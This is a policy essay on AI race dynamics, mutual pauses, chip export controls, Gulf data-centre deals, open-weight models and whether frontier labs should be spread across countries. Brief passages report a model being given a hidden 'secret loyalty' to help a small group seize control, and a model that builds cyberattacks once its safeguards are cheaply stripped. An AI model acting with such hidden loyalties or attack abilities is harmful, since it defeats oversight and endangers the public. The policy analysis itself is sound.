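A country can slow its own labs without an agreement, but some ways of slowing them make the world less safe. In Gan's model, two countries racing at full speed have an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The leader could impose a monthly ceiling on risk, which slows development whenever the danger gets too high. For the leader's labs considered alone, the ceiling lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, but with a foreign follower racing, it raises the global chance from 80 to 97 percent.

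The ceiling does this because it slows the leader late in the takeoff, when models are already very capable. The follower then catches up, so two countries run extremely dangerous systems for longer, and one of them has much less safety knowledge. Making the leader's researchers use AI models that are several months old has a similar effect and raises the global risk to 87 percent.

Slowing down earlier reduces the risk more. If the leader puts 5 percent of its computing power into capability research and 25 percent into safety throughout the takeoff, the global risk falls to 41 percent. If the leader instead pauses for 12 months at the start to do safety research, the risk falls to 29 percent, but the leader loses its entire lead. If the follower also pauses for those 12 months, the risk is 27 percent and the leader keeps its lead. A two-year mutual pause lowers the risk to 7 percent.

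These figures all assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes the takeoff, perhaps because it can then protect everyone. If the other country's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, the risk after a two-year mutual pause is 79 percent. Pausing together is much more worthwhile if the countries also agree on what happens afterwards.

### When rivals would choose restraint

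In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can slow down without a treaty or inspectors if the danger is high enough. In this equilibrium, once the leader has gone as far as safety research allows, it slows to the speed of that research while its rival catches up, and then both advance together at that speed. The leader has to give up its lead, which governments may find harder than firms do.

The result depends on four quantities. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. Let λ be the effective rate of disaster when both race. Pacing can last if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and racing can last if λ is at most (1 − g)α. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1. Between the limits, either can last, and the outcome depends on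 what each firm expects of the other. If safety research speeds up to 90 percent of the firms' top speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so pacing can last even when racing is much less dangerous.

If new models stay hidden for six months and g is 0.5, a firm that cheats can build a lead worth three months of full-speed development before its rival reacts. At moderate levels of danger, pacing fails if models stay hidden longer than a certain time, but at high levels it survives any delay because racing is bad even for the firm that gets ahead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that labs let outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, track their internal models. A lab could do this before any treaty existed.

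Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, could be in each state's own interest. In their model, two states choose whether to pause or race. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins, its AI has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

Suppose two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure superintelligence is possible. The formulas then imply that both will race if losing control of AI is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each will pause whatever the other does. In between, each wants to pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. A government that thinks a catastrophe could kill most of its citizens would presumably put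 the ratio well above 1.6.

Roussel and colleagues write that racing dominates when states are nearly level, but their formulas imply that exact equals can agree to a mutual pause more easily than unequal rivals. If one state has an 88 percent chance of winning when both pause, the follower will agree to a pause only if a catastrophe is at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good, because a follower that expects to lose has more reason to gamble. In Gan's model, equality makes a pause harder to police. Both could be true, since equals may find it easier to agree on terms but then have less time to react if one of them cheats.

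The evidence that governments are moving towards a moratorium isn't very convincing. Roussel and colleagues point to open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the creation of national safety institutes. These show that governments have heard the warnings, but founding an institute is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a chance to lead in AI.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that bigger dangers don't stop a race that is already under way. Because a catastrophe would hit every country, its size cancels out when one of them decides whether to go first. The paper contrasts this with a RAND model in which countries decide before the race begins and a large enough danger makes cooperation stable.

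The disagreement is about whether one country's restraint reduces the total danger. Restraint achieves almost nothing if a rival will build the same unsafe system next month anyway, but it does reduce the danger if it leads the rival to stop or take more care. An agreement with good monitoring is one way to get rivals to respond like that, and this is probably easier before several new labs have reached the frontier.

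### Trading technology for restraint

A leader could also make restraint worthwhile for followers by sharing technology with them. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which the follower gives up one dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power under a treaty in which they promise not to build nuclear weapons. Only nine of the roughly 40 countries that could build such weapons have done so, although alliances also help explain this.

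Paying the follower works less well than sharing technology with it. If the follower gets all the money at once, it can keep it and resume the race. If it gets regular payments, the leader will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the follower to be a threat, so the follower, foreseeing this, refuses the deal. Shared technology keeps the follower strong enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its word, which gives both a continuing reason to comply. Stafford and Trager find that sharing technology can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

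When being first is very valuable, an agreement to slow down may require a moderate gap between the leader and the follower. A follower that is almost level would rather try to win, and the leader has no need to bargain with one that is far behind. Most middle powers are far behind today, which puts them in a weak bargaining position. A credible plan to build a frontier lab might strengthen their position, even if they would be happy to give up the lab as part of a deal.

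Technology sharing conflicts with Gan's advice because it increases diffusion. In his main case, halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and faster diffusion should shorten it. The leader could reduce this problem by offering access to finished models, medical discoveries or safety methods while withholding the techniques for training more capable systems.

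### Three or more near-equals

None of these models of agreements between AI rivals includes a third country, so applying them to frontier labs spread across more countries is partly guesswork. Roussel and colleagues conjecture, based on Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, that extra players would make a moratorium harder.

In Gan's payoffs, survival is worth 1 to a country and full control over AI is worth another 4, of which each of two rivals expects half after a race. For a rough calculation with three equal countries, suppose each expects a third and the costs and risks stay the same. The payoff from racing falls from 1.0 to 0.6, exactly what a country gets by waiting while a rival advances. A country that caught a cheater would then gain nothing by restarting. If a three-way race is more dangerous than a two-way race, the country would lose by restarting, so its threat to do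 so would not be credible.

Even if the countries somehow made that threat credible, the response window they need would rise from 6.9 to 14.4 months, longer than the 12 months in the main case, because the gains from cheating would grow and the gains from cooperating would shrink. At half the monitoring cost, they would need 7.2 months. This extrapolation uses invented payoffs and isn't a theorem, but it suggests that splitting the prize among more rivals could weaken an agreement even if all of them are equally easy to inspect.

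The result depends on the three being separate rivals. Allies that expect to share the benefits of winning would behave more like one party, so a frontier lab in France should do less damage to an American-Chinese agreement than one in a country that trusts neither side. It therefore makes little sense to count France as a third rival equal to the other two, although the United States and France could still disagree about when to restart, and China might not believe that France would stop just because the United States had promised to.

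The cost of monitoring also depends on how the countries organise it. If each country inspects all the others separately, two countries need two inspection programmes, three need six, and five need 20. A joint inspectorate would need only one programme for each country, so the cost per member could stay about the same as the group grows. The hardest member to monitor would be the one with the shortest response window, probably one with a lot of its own computing power, and a single member like that could force everyone to accept stricter inspections.

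Countries far behind the frontier matter less at first, but a long pause gives them time to catch up. Under Gan's formula for a rival that copies nothing from the leader, a lab two years behind with 1 percent of the leader's computing power would need about three years to reach a paused frontier, if its computing power grew as fast as the leader's. Copying the leader's methods would shorten that time. The United States and China could probably ignore such a lab during a one-year pause, but they would need its government's cooperation to pause for five years.

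## What more host countries do to the control of chips and data centres

A pause is hard to police when nobody knows how many chips each country has, because a follower with plenty of computing power can catch up quickly. Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI development by controlling advanced chips and the data centres that hold them. Spreading labs across more countries affects it mainly by increasing the number of host governments.

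### Why chips are a point of control

Chips are easier to track than data and algorithms, which people can copy in minutes. They are physical objects with serial numbers. Each one costs tens of thousands of dollars, and each of the newest uses about as much electricity as an American home. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of them working together, which is hard to hide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that governments should build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt frontier AI if they decide to. Monitoring chips is a large part of this idea, although the paper warns that AI projects may not always be as visible as they are now.

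Only a few companies can make these chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to make nearly all the leading AI chips, most of which the Californian company Nvidia designs. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) writes that every layer of AI production has bottlenecks like these. Späth concludes that no country outside the United States and China can realistically become independent, however much it spends, and that the others can only choose among forms of "managed dependency".

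Much of this chain is abroad, but the United States can still control most of what it produces. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export law also covers chips that foreign factories such as TSMC's make with American software or equipment. A Saudi company that buys Nvidia chips from a factory in Taiwan therefore needs permission from Washington.

Some possible hosts control parts of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands, one of the founders of EFAI, licenses ASML's exports, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. The United States can't dictate terms to these countries as easily as to one that only buys chips.

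### From the export licence to the training run

There are several steps between an export rule and a training run. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether a company may ship chips to a particular buyer. The buyer installs them in a data centre and often rents them out. The data centre's operator then has to know who its customers are, and the customers choose what to train. American rules mostly govern who may use the chips and restrict some military and weapons uses, but they don't require anyone to test the resulting model for safety.

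BIS can demand a lot of information when it reviews an export licence application. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved certain chip exports to China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The buyer must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory must check every shipment before it leaves the United States. The applicant must also list all remote users from China, Russia and six other places. Since BIS can ask for this, it could also ask what the customers are training.

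Smugglers avoid all these steps. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody records where chips go after the first sale. Sellers can also be deceived about a buyer or fail to check carefully. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, and some of those chips may have gone to China.

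A Chinese company can also rent chips in a third country instead of importing them. According to Mondaq, BIS guidance from May 2026 confirmed that a company headquartered in China needs a licence to receive advanced chips anywhere, including Singapore or the United Arab Emirates. But a company that only rents computing time doesn't receive any chips, so a local data centre could buy the hardware and sell the company time on it.

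### American rules at the end of 2026

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), would have created a worldwide licensing system that exempted close allies and capped most other countries at roughly 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027. It also added a control on exporting the weights (trained parameters) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded most of it, including the control on weights, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

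No worldwide cap replaced it. BIS requires licences for chip exports to countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and to other groups of countries it considers risky, including Saudi Arabia. In November it added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Johnson reports that the commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to those five countries will be diverted. Exports to labs in France, Germany, Japan or South Korea generally need no licence. The United States therefore currently has no routine way to attach conditions to chips for the middle powers most likely to build frontier labs.

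American companies are largely exempt from the licence requirement for advanced chips in the five added countries. A Brazilian lab needs a licence to import these chips, while Microsoft can usually equip a data centre in the same city without one, as long as the exporter reports the sale. This makes it easier for American labs to expand abroad than for foreign labs to start.

The November rule also covers remote rental, which BIS (2026) describes as bringing the controls on access into line with those on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each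 operation. An H100 manages about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the threshold is about

12,000,000 / (1,980 × 8) ≈ 760 H100 chips.

On the assumptions used earlier for EFAI, 760 chips could perform about 10^25 operations in a year, which is half of what was used to train GPT-4 and about a fiftieth of what was used to train Grok 4. The threshold would therefore prevent frontier training at any one site, if operators obey it. A customer could try to get around it by renting a little from many data centres, but the rule counts the combined computing power of facilities that work together. Somebody would have to notice that they are working together, though, which is harder if the operators are in ten countries and each sees only its own contract.

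Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such customers have 90 days to get a licence. In the same week as the new rule, *US approved sale of Nvidia, AMD chips to Chinese companies, FT reports* (Arab News, 2026) reported that Washington had approved direct sales to Chinese firms. When one government holds a control, the control can change whenever that government's policy does, and American policy on chips for China has changed direction several times since 2022.

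### What each new host adds

Once the chips have arrived, possession matters more than any licence, because the host government controls the building and the power supply. It can refuse to admit inspectors or order the operator to ignore instructions from abroad. Every host government covered by a pause has to enforce it, so each new host adds another government whose cooperation is needed. Each host also has its own export office, which decides whether chips may move on to another country, and some of those offices are small or reluctant to offend a neighbour.

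More sites also give thieves more chances to steal model weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a single disk and could be sent abroad in a little over two hours on an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection. Whoever gets the file can usually train away the model's safeguards.

If each site storing a frontier model had a 5 percent chance of having it stolen in a given year, and the sites were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be about 10 percent with two sites and 40 percent with ten. Real sites aren't independent, because a flaw in shared software could expose all of them. Thieves would also choose the weakest site, so one badly guarded data centre could add more risk than nine well-guarded ones.

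The risk of theft depends on the number of copies of frontier weights, wherever the lab that trained them has its headquarters. A new lab two years behind the frontier has little worth stealing. An American lab that serves its best model from Abu Dhabi exposes that model to another set of guards, staff and spies, although no new lab exists. Hosting weights abroad makes no difference in models of a race between labs, but it increases the risk of theft. A control on exporting weights would have been most useful for such hosting.

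Supporters of dispersal can reply that new hosts still have to buy from the same few suppliers. A country that wants to stay near the frontier needs new chips every year or two, so the suppliers can attach conditions to each sale. If computing power elsewhere doubles every six months, as in Gan's model of a pause, a country that gets no new chips for two years falls to a sixteenth of its former share. In 2024 BIS used this dependence in a scheme that let approved foreign data centres receive chips faster, but only if the host government gave assurances that the technology would be safe and secure (Export Compliance Daily, 2024).

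Withholding chips only stops a country from adding computing power, so the threat is weaker during an agreed pause. If every country has promised to stop training bigger models, one that wants to cheat may already have enough chips to do so. Suppliers have the most influence before a host has built up a large stock.

### The Gulf deals

The Gulf is the best test so far of whether dependence leads to good conditions. During Donald Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. Its core, according to *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026), is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is developing with Nvidia and other American companies. The two governments reached a preliminary deal for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, reportedly 500,000 a year, with a fifth for G42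 and the rest for American companies operating there. The Emirates promised to protect the technology from diversion and to finance American data centres at least as large as their own.

The first big licences were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. If one GB300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, each licence covered roughly 88,000 H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI has. On the same day, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, 17 times as many as its licence allowed.

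In July 2026 the United States gave up most of its case-by-case control over advanced chip exports to the Emirates. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, no longer need a licence for these chips, and neither do eight American companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. State-owned companies still need one unless the US Bureau of Industry and Security approves them by name. It has approved G42 and its subsidiary Core42, but both approvals expire on 6 April 2027, and the two must apply again if they haven't become American companies by then.

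The United States is using access to chips to bring a foreign government's flagship AI company under American law. If it succeeds, Abu Dhabi will have more data centres, but the main company running them will also have to obey the US government. That may be the best way to spread AI development without weakening safety coordination, because the US government could order the company to stop a training run in Abu Dhabi, just as it could stop one in Texas. It would still need Emirati cooperation if the company refused.

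But a gap in the rule would let a laboratory inside an Emirati ministry buy as many advanced chips as it could afford, indefinitely and without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the Emirates are the only member of their new export category that doesn't belong to any multilateral export control regime. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the change ends debate within the administration about licences for companies like G42. Those licences had been contentious because the companies might serve Chinese customers.

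None of the conditions in the July rule concerns AI safety. BIS didn't ask for outside testing of models, limits on training runs or a promise to join a slowdown. It justified the favourable treatment partly by citing the Emirates' help during American strikes on Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the royal behind G42 had also bought 49 percent of a Trump crypto company. Dependence on American chips gives Washington leverage, but it has so far used that leverage for purposes other than AI safety.

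Saudi Arabia got a less generous deal and is not in the favoured category, so Humain still depends on licences. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced plans for around 27,000 more chips and up to 84 megawatts of capacity, starting in the last quarter of the year. Fifty of those megawatts are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). A separate 500-megawatt project is for Elon Musk's xAI. Most of the known Saudi capacity will therefore serve American companies, as in the Emirates.

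The expansion has continued through a war and a crisis at its main supplier. In October, an Nvidia executive said the conflict with Iran had not changed the company's Gulf plans (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the following month. Analysts told Hancock that the company would probably honour its existing contracts but check more carefully where its chips end up. Some members of Congress want to add several chip-control bills to the annual defence act, including the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location.

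### How far China's own chips weaken the control

All this leverage depends on buyers having no other supplier, and in China they increasingly have one. Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the export controls, by Huang's account in AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). By the first half of 2026 it had 34 percent and Huawei had 28 percent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing was already steering buyers towards Chinese chips.

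These shares make the control look weaker than it is, because the controls have kept the market small. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but not to catch up, because the controls limit what it needs most in order to expand. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, puts all Chinese suppliers together at more than half of their home market. If that means they produce about twice as much as Huawei alone, China makes roughly 8 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

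The United States can still slow China down by withholding chips, but it can no longer expect China to accept conditions in exchange for them. Each cut-off also weakens American leverage, because it gives buyers another reason to pay for an alternative. For now Huawei has few chips to spare for export, so a new host that rejected American terms would find it hard to equip a frontier lab. If Huawei could supply the Gulf in quantity, most of the reply to opponents of dispersal would no longer hold.

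### Open-weight models

A country or company can also get near-frontier AI by downloading an open model instead of training its own. Späth calls this the "rubber-band dynamic", because open models have repeatedly closed the gap with the frontier within months. The availability of these models reduces the need for new national labs, since a government that wants capable AI for its hospitals or army can adapt a Chinese model. It also leaves export officials with almost no control over the spread of capabilities.

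In November 2026 the chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American businesses' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that businesses, from start-ups to the largest companies, increasingly use these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American ones (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The three case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

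The chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove from American telephone networks. They think models will be harder to trace, because a developer can download one, modify it, rename it and build it into another product. Parts of the report read like politicians making a case against China, which the chairmen are, such as the claim that Beijing is closing the gap with "stolen intelligence". But their point about tracing is right, and it would also apply to an open model from France.

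The committees' most worrying evidence concerns hacking. In September 2026 an American frontier developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks by itself, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That five-month gap is less than half the 11-month lag that scaling01's trend lines implied for Chinese models' general abilities. The committees put the cost of removing the Zhipu model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing time. They also cite press reports that the attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks that autumn used a Chinese hacking tool with a model from DeepSeek.

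Chips still limit what people can do with a downloaded model, but not enough to prevent this kind of misuse. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two standard eight-chip servers can run a one-terabyte model, and two servers are too few for export controls to detect. Serving millions of users or training a better model takes far more hardware, so compute governance remains useful against big projects but does little about small ones.

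The committees' recommendations mostly protect American users. The committees propose a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and a list of components for AI products so that buyers know which model each one uses. These measures would not stop anyone abroad from downloading Chinese models. The committees also want the United States to develop competitive open-weight models. This could reduce dependence on China, but it would add more powerful models that nobody can withdraw once they are released.

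Withholding a dangerous model works only if every lab with a comparable model withholds its own too. At present that depends mostly on the United States and China, and China has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, the supply of near-frontier open models would shrink sharply. With each new country that hosts a frontier lab, another government would have to agree to withhold models, and the EU has already committed some of its programmes to openness.

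### Which checks still work with ten hosts

Checks that track the chips themselves still work well when labs are spread across more countries, but checks that require entering a building or reading a lab's records get harder with each additional government involved.

| Check | What it can show | Main source of extra work | With ten hosts instead of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip | More chipmakers | About as good |
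| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | More chips | About as good |
| Satellite images and power records | Where large data centres are | More sites | Nearly as good |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building | More sites and governments | Worse |
| Monitoring of training runs | What the chips are computing | More labs and governments | Worse |

A chip registry would record every advanced chip when it leaves the factory and each time it changes hands. TSMC makes nearly all of these chips, so the number of countries buying them hardly matters. Getting Huawei and its manufacturers to take part matters much more, but that problem already exists with only two host countries, and a French lab using Nvidia chips would not make it worse. A registry would also have to account for the millions of chips already sold.

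To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number and times how long the chip takes to sign the number with a secret key and return it. No signal travels faster than 300,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away (300,000 × 0.01 / 2). China's border is more than 2,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so a server in Abu Dhabi could confirm that a chip had not gone to China. Each additional host country needs only another server or two. The check fails if someone extracts the key. It helps against smuggling but not remote rental, because it can't show who is using the chip.

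Each host country must consent to on-site inspections. A joint inspectorate could reduce the cost, but every government could still delay a visit or declare part of a site secret. Monitoring training runs is more intrusive, because inspectors need records of what the chips computed, and those records could reveal a lab's methods. A new host with its own lab to protect has more reason to object than one that only rents buildings to American companies.

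The simplest way to get consent to inspections is to make it a condition of buying the chips. Washington could have set this condition for the Emirates in July 2026, and it can still set it for Humain, and for G42 when G42's approval expires. European governments would probably refuse American inspectors but might accept international ones. They would also want the same inspectors to visit American data centres, which hold most of the world's AI chips.

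## How labs under several governments could act as a check

European governments that want inspectors in American data centres don't fully trust Washington to police its own labs. The pluralist case for dispersal comes from this distrust. Its supporters claim that labs under several governments would stop any one government or company from gaining unmatched power, keep one government's bad decision from binding every lab, try a wider range of safety methods, and give more countries a voice in negotiations. Each claim has some merit, but a frontier lab is often an expensive way to get the benefit.

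### Concentrated power and the one-project debate

In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, the research organisation Forethought asks whether the West should merge its work on AGI into a single project. A merger would end the race among Western labs, but it would also leave one organisation with more computing power than any lab has today and no Western rival. Forethought is very unsure, but its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

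Forethought gives several reasons why rivals limit a lab's power. Rival labs employ people with the skill to notice wrongdoing and a commercial reason to expose it. Competition also pushes each lab to sell its best models widely and cheaply, so outsiders get capabilities close to the lab's own. A single project with no rivals could keep its strongest model to itself. Someone inside it could then give the model a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve one person or group, and few outsiders would have the expertise to detect it. In the worst case, a small group could use such a model to take permanent control of a country.

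Keeping several projects means accepting more racing. Forethought thinks the harm from this is modest, because governments can regulate competition at home and labs sometimes compete to look safer. It also doubts that a merger would make the race with China less intense. Pooling Western chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time for a pause, but China might respond by merging its own labs and trying harder to steal the merged project's model.

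The answer depends heavily on how dangerous AI itself is. Forethought's researchers put the risk of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent. In Gan's main scenario, going from three racing labs to two lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent. Anyone who believed Gan's figures would accept a good deal of concentrated power in exchange for the lower risk, but someone who thought the whole risk was 5 percent would not.

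Forethought's argument is mostly about the number of projects, and it changes when the number of governments changes too. Three American companies can keep one another from monopolising AI, but all three must obey American law, so they are a weak check on an American president. The many Chinese labs are a weak check on Beijing for the same reason. Only a lab outside a government's reach can stop that government from having the best AI to itself, which is probably the best argument for spreading labs across countries.

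A foreign lab can act as a check only if it is close behind the leader. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could end the present balance among states and put itself on top. If AI research speeds up tenfold during a takeoff, as Gan assumes, a European lab two years behind could not prevent this. If progress stays gradual, two years may be close enough, but a decisive lead is also much less likely, so Europe would have less need for the protection.

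Nuclear weapons give some states another way to resist domination. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not make nuclear deterrence obsolete. An attacker could never fully test a plan to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once, and the defender could add decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its bombs. Even a state with an enormous AI-driven advantage could not safely invade a nuclear power. If Fearon is right, France's nuclear-armed submarines protect it from domination better than a French lab would. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally have more to gain from a lab. Fearon worries more about AI that helps small groups build biological or chemical weapons, and each additional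 lab is one more possible source of such a model.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government tried to make Anthropic, a leading lab, give up some of its safety rules. This account comes mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI makes possible.

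On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened either to designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or to treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws, so the dispute went to two courts.

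In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The Pentagon had said Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the evidence showed that the company can't access or change a model once the military has it. Lin struck down the designation under one law and blocked Trump's ban and the ban on contractors.

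On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. That law defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage, malicious functions and other ways to "manipulate" a system, and Anthropic argued that this requires hostile intent. The majority rejected that argument and read "manipulate" as simply to arrange, operate or control, so Anthropic's motives did not matter, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade group, had filed a brief on Anthropic's side. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deception. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also feared that overly constrained models could shut down and make military operations fail.

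Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Under the two current rulings, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own supply chain but can't stop contractors from dealing with the company on unrelated work.

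The attempted contractor ban shows how much leverage a host government has over a lab. Anthropic relies on Amazon for cloud computing and Nvidia for chips, and according to Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026), the company would not survive losing such ties. Independent courts protected Anthropic from the worst of this, but a lab in a country with weaker courts might well have given in.

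Having several labs in one country gave the US government more bargaining power. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and OpenAI quickly signed a contract. A lab can refuse a government longest when nobody else can supply what the government wants, and each additional American lab makes the others easier to replace. Having many labs under one government is therefore a poor defence against that government.

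### An order that cut off everyone

Three months after the designation, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that by the next day Anthropic had shut off both models for all customers worldwide, because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

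The Commerce Department's order on Anthropic cut off access for businesses and governments in allied countries without warning or contractual remedy, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). It also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The department lifted the order after less than three weeks. A senior official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reports.

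It is debatable whether this was a bad decision. Mythos and Fable raised real security concerns, and any safety agreement would need governments that can take a dangerous model off the market within a day. But the US government used this power abruptly and gave its allies no say. A strong European lab could have kept those allies supplied, but it could also have kept selling a comparable model even if the American one really had been too dangerous.

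Spreading labs across several governments makes it more likely that at least one lab is trustworthy, but also that at least one is reckless. Suppose five governments host labs, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of making a terrible decision. The chance that all five do so is 0.2^5, or 0.03 percent, so a customer who needs just one trustworthy supplier is far better off than with a single host. But the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single host, which is much worse if one reckless lab could cause a catastrophe for everybody. Both effects are smaller in practice because governments copy one another. Dispersal protects well against losing access to AI, or against a government that forces its labs to serve it, but it doesn't protect against an accident at the most careless lab.

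### Whether a lab abroad would be freer

After the dispute with the Pentagon, British officials reportedly worked on proposals for a larger Anthropic office in London and a dual stock listing, according to Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* reports that London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, invited the company to move to the city. A bigger office or a second listing would not have freed Anthropic from American law, because it would still have been an American company.

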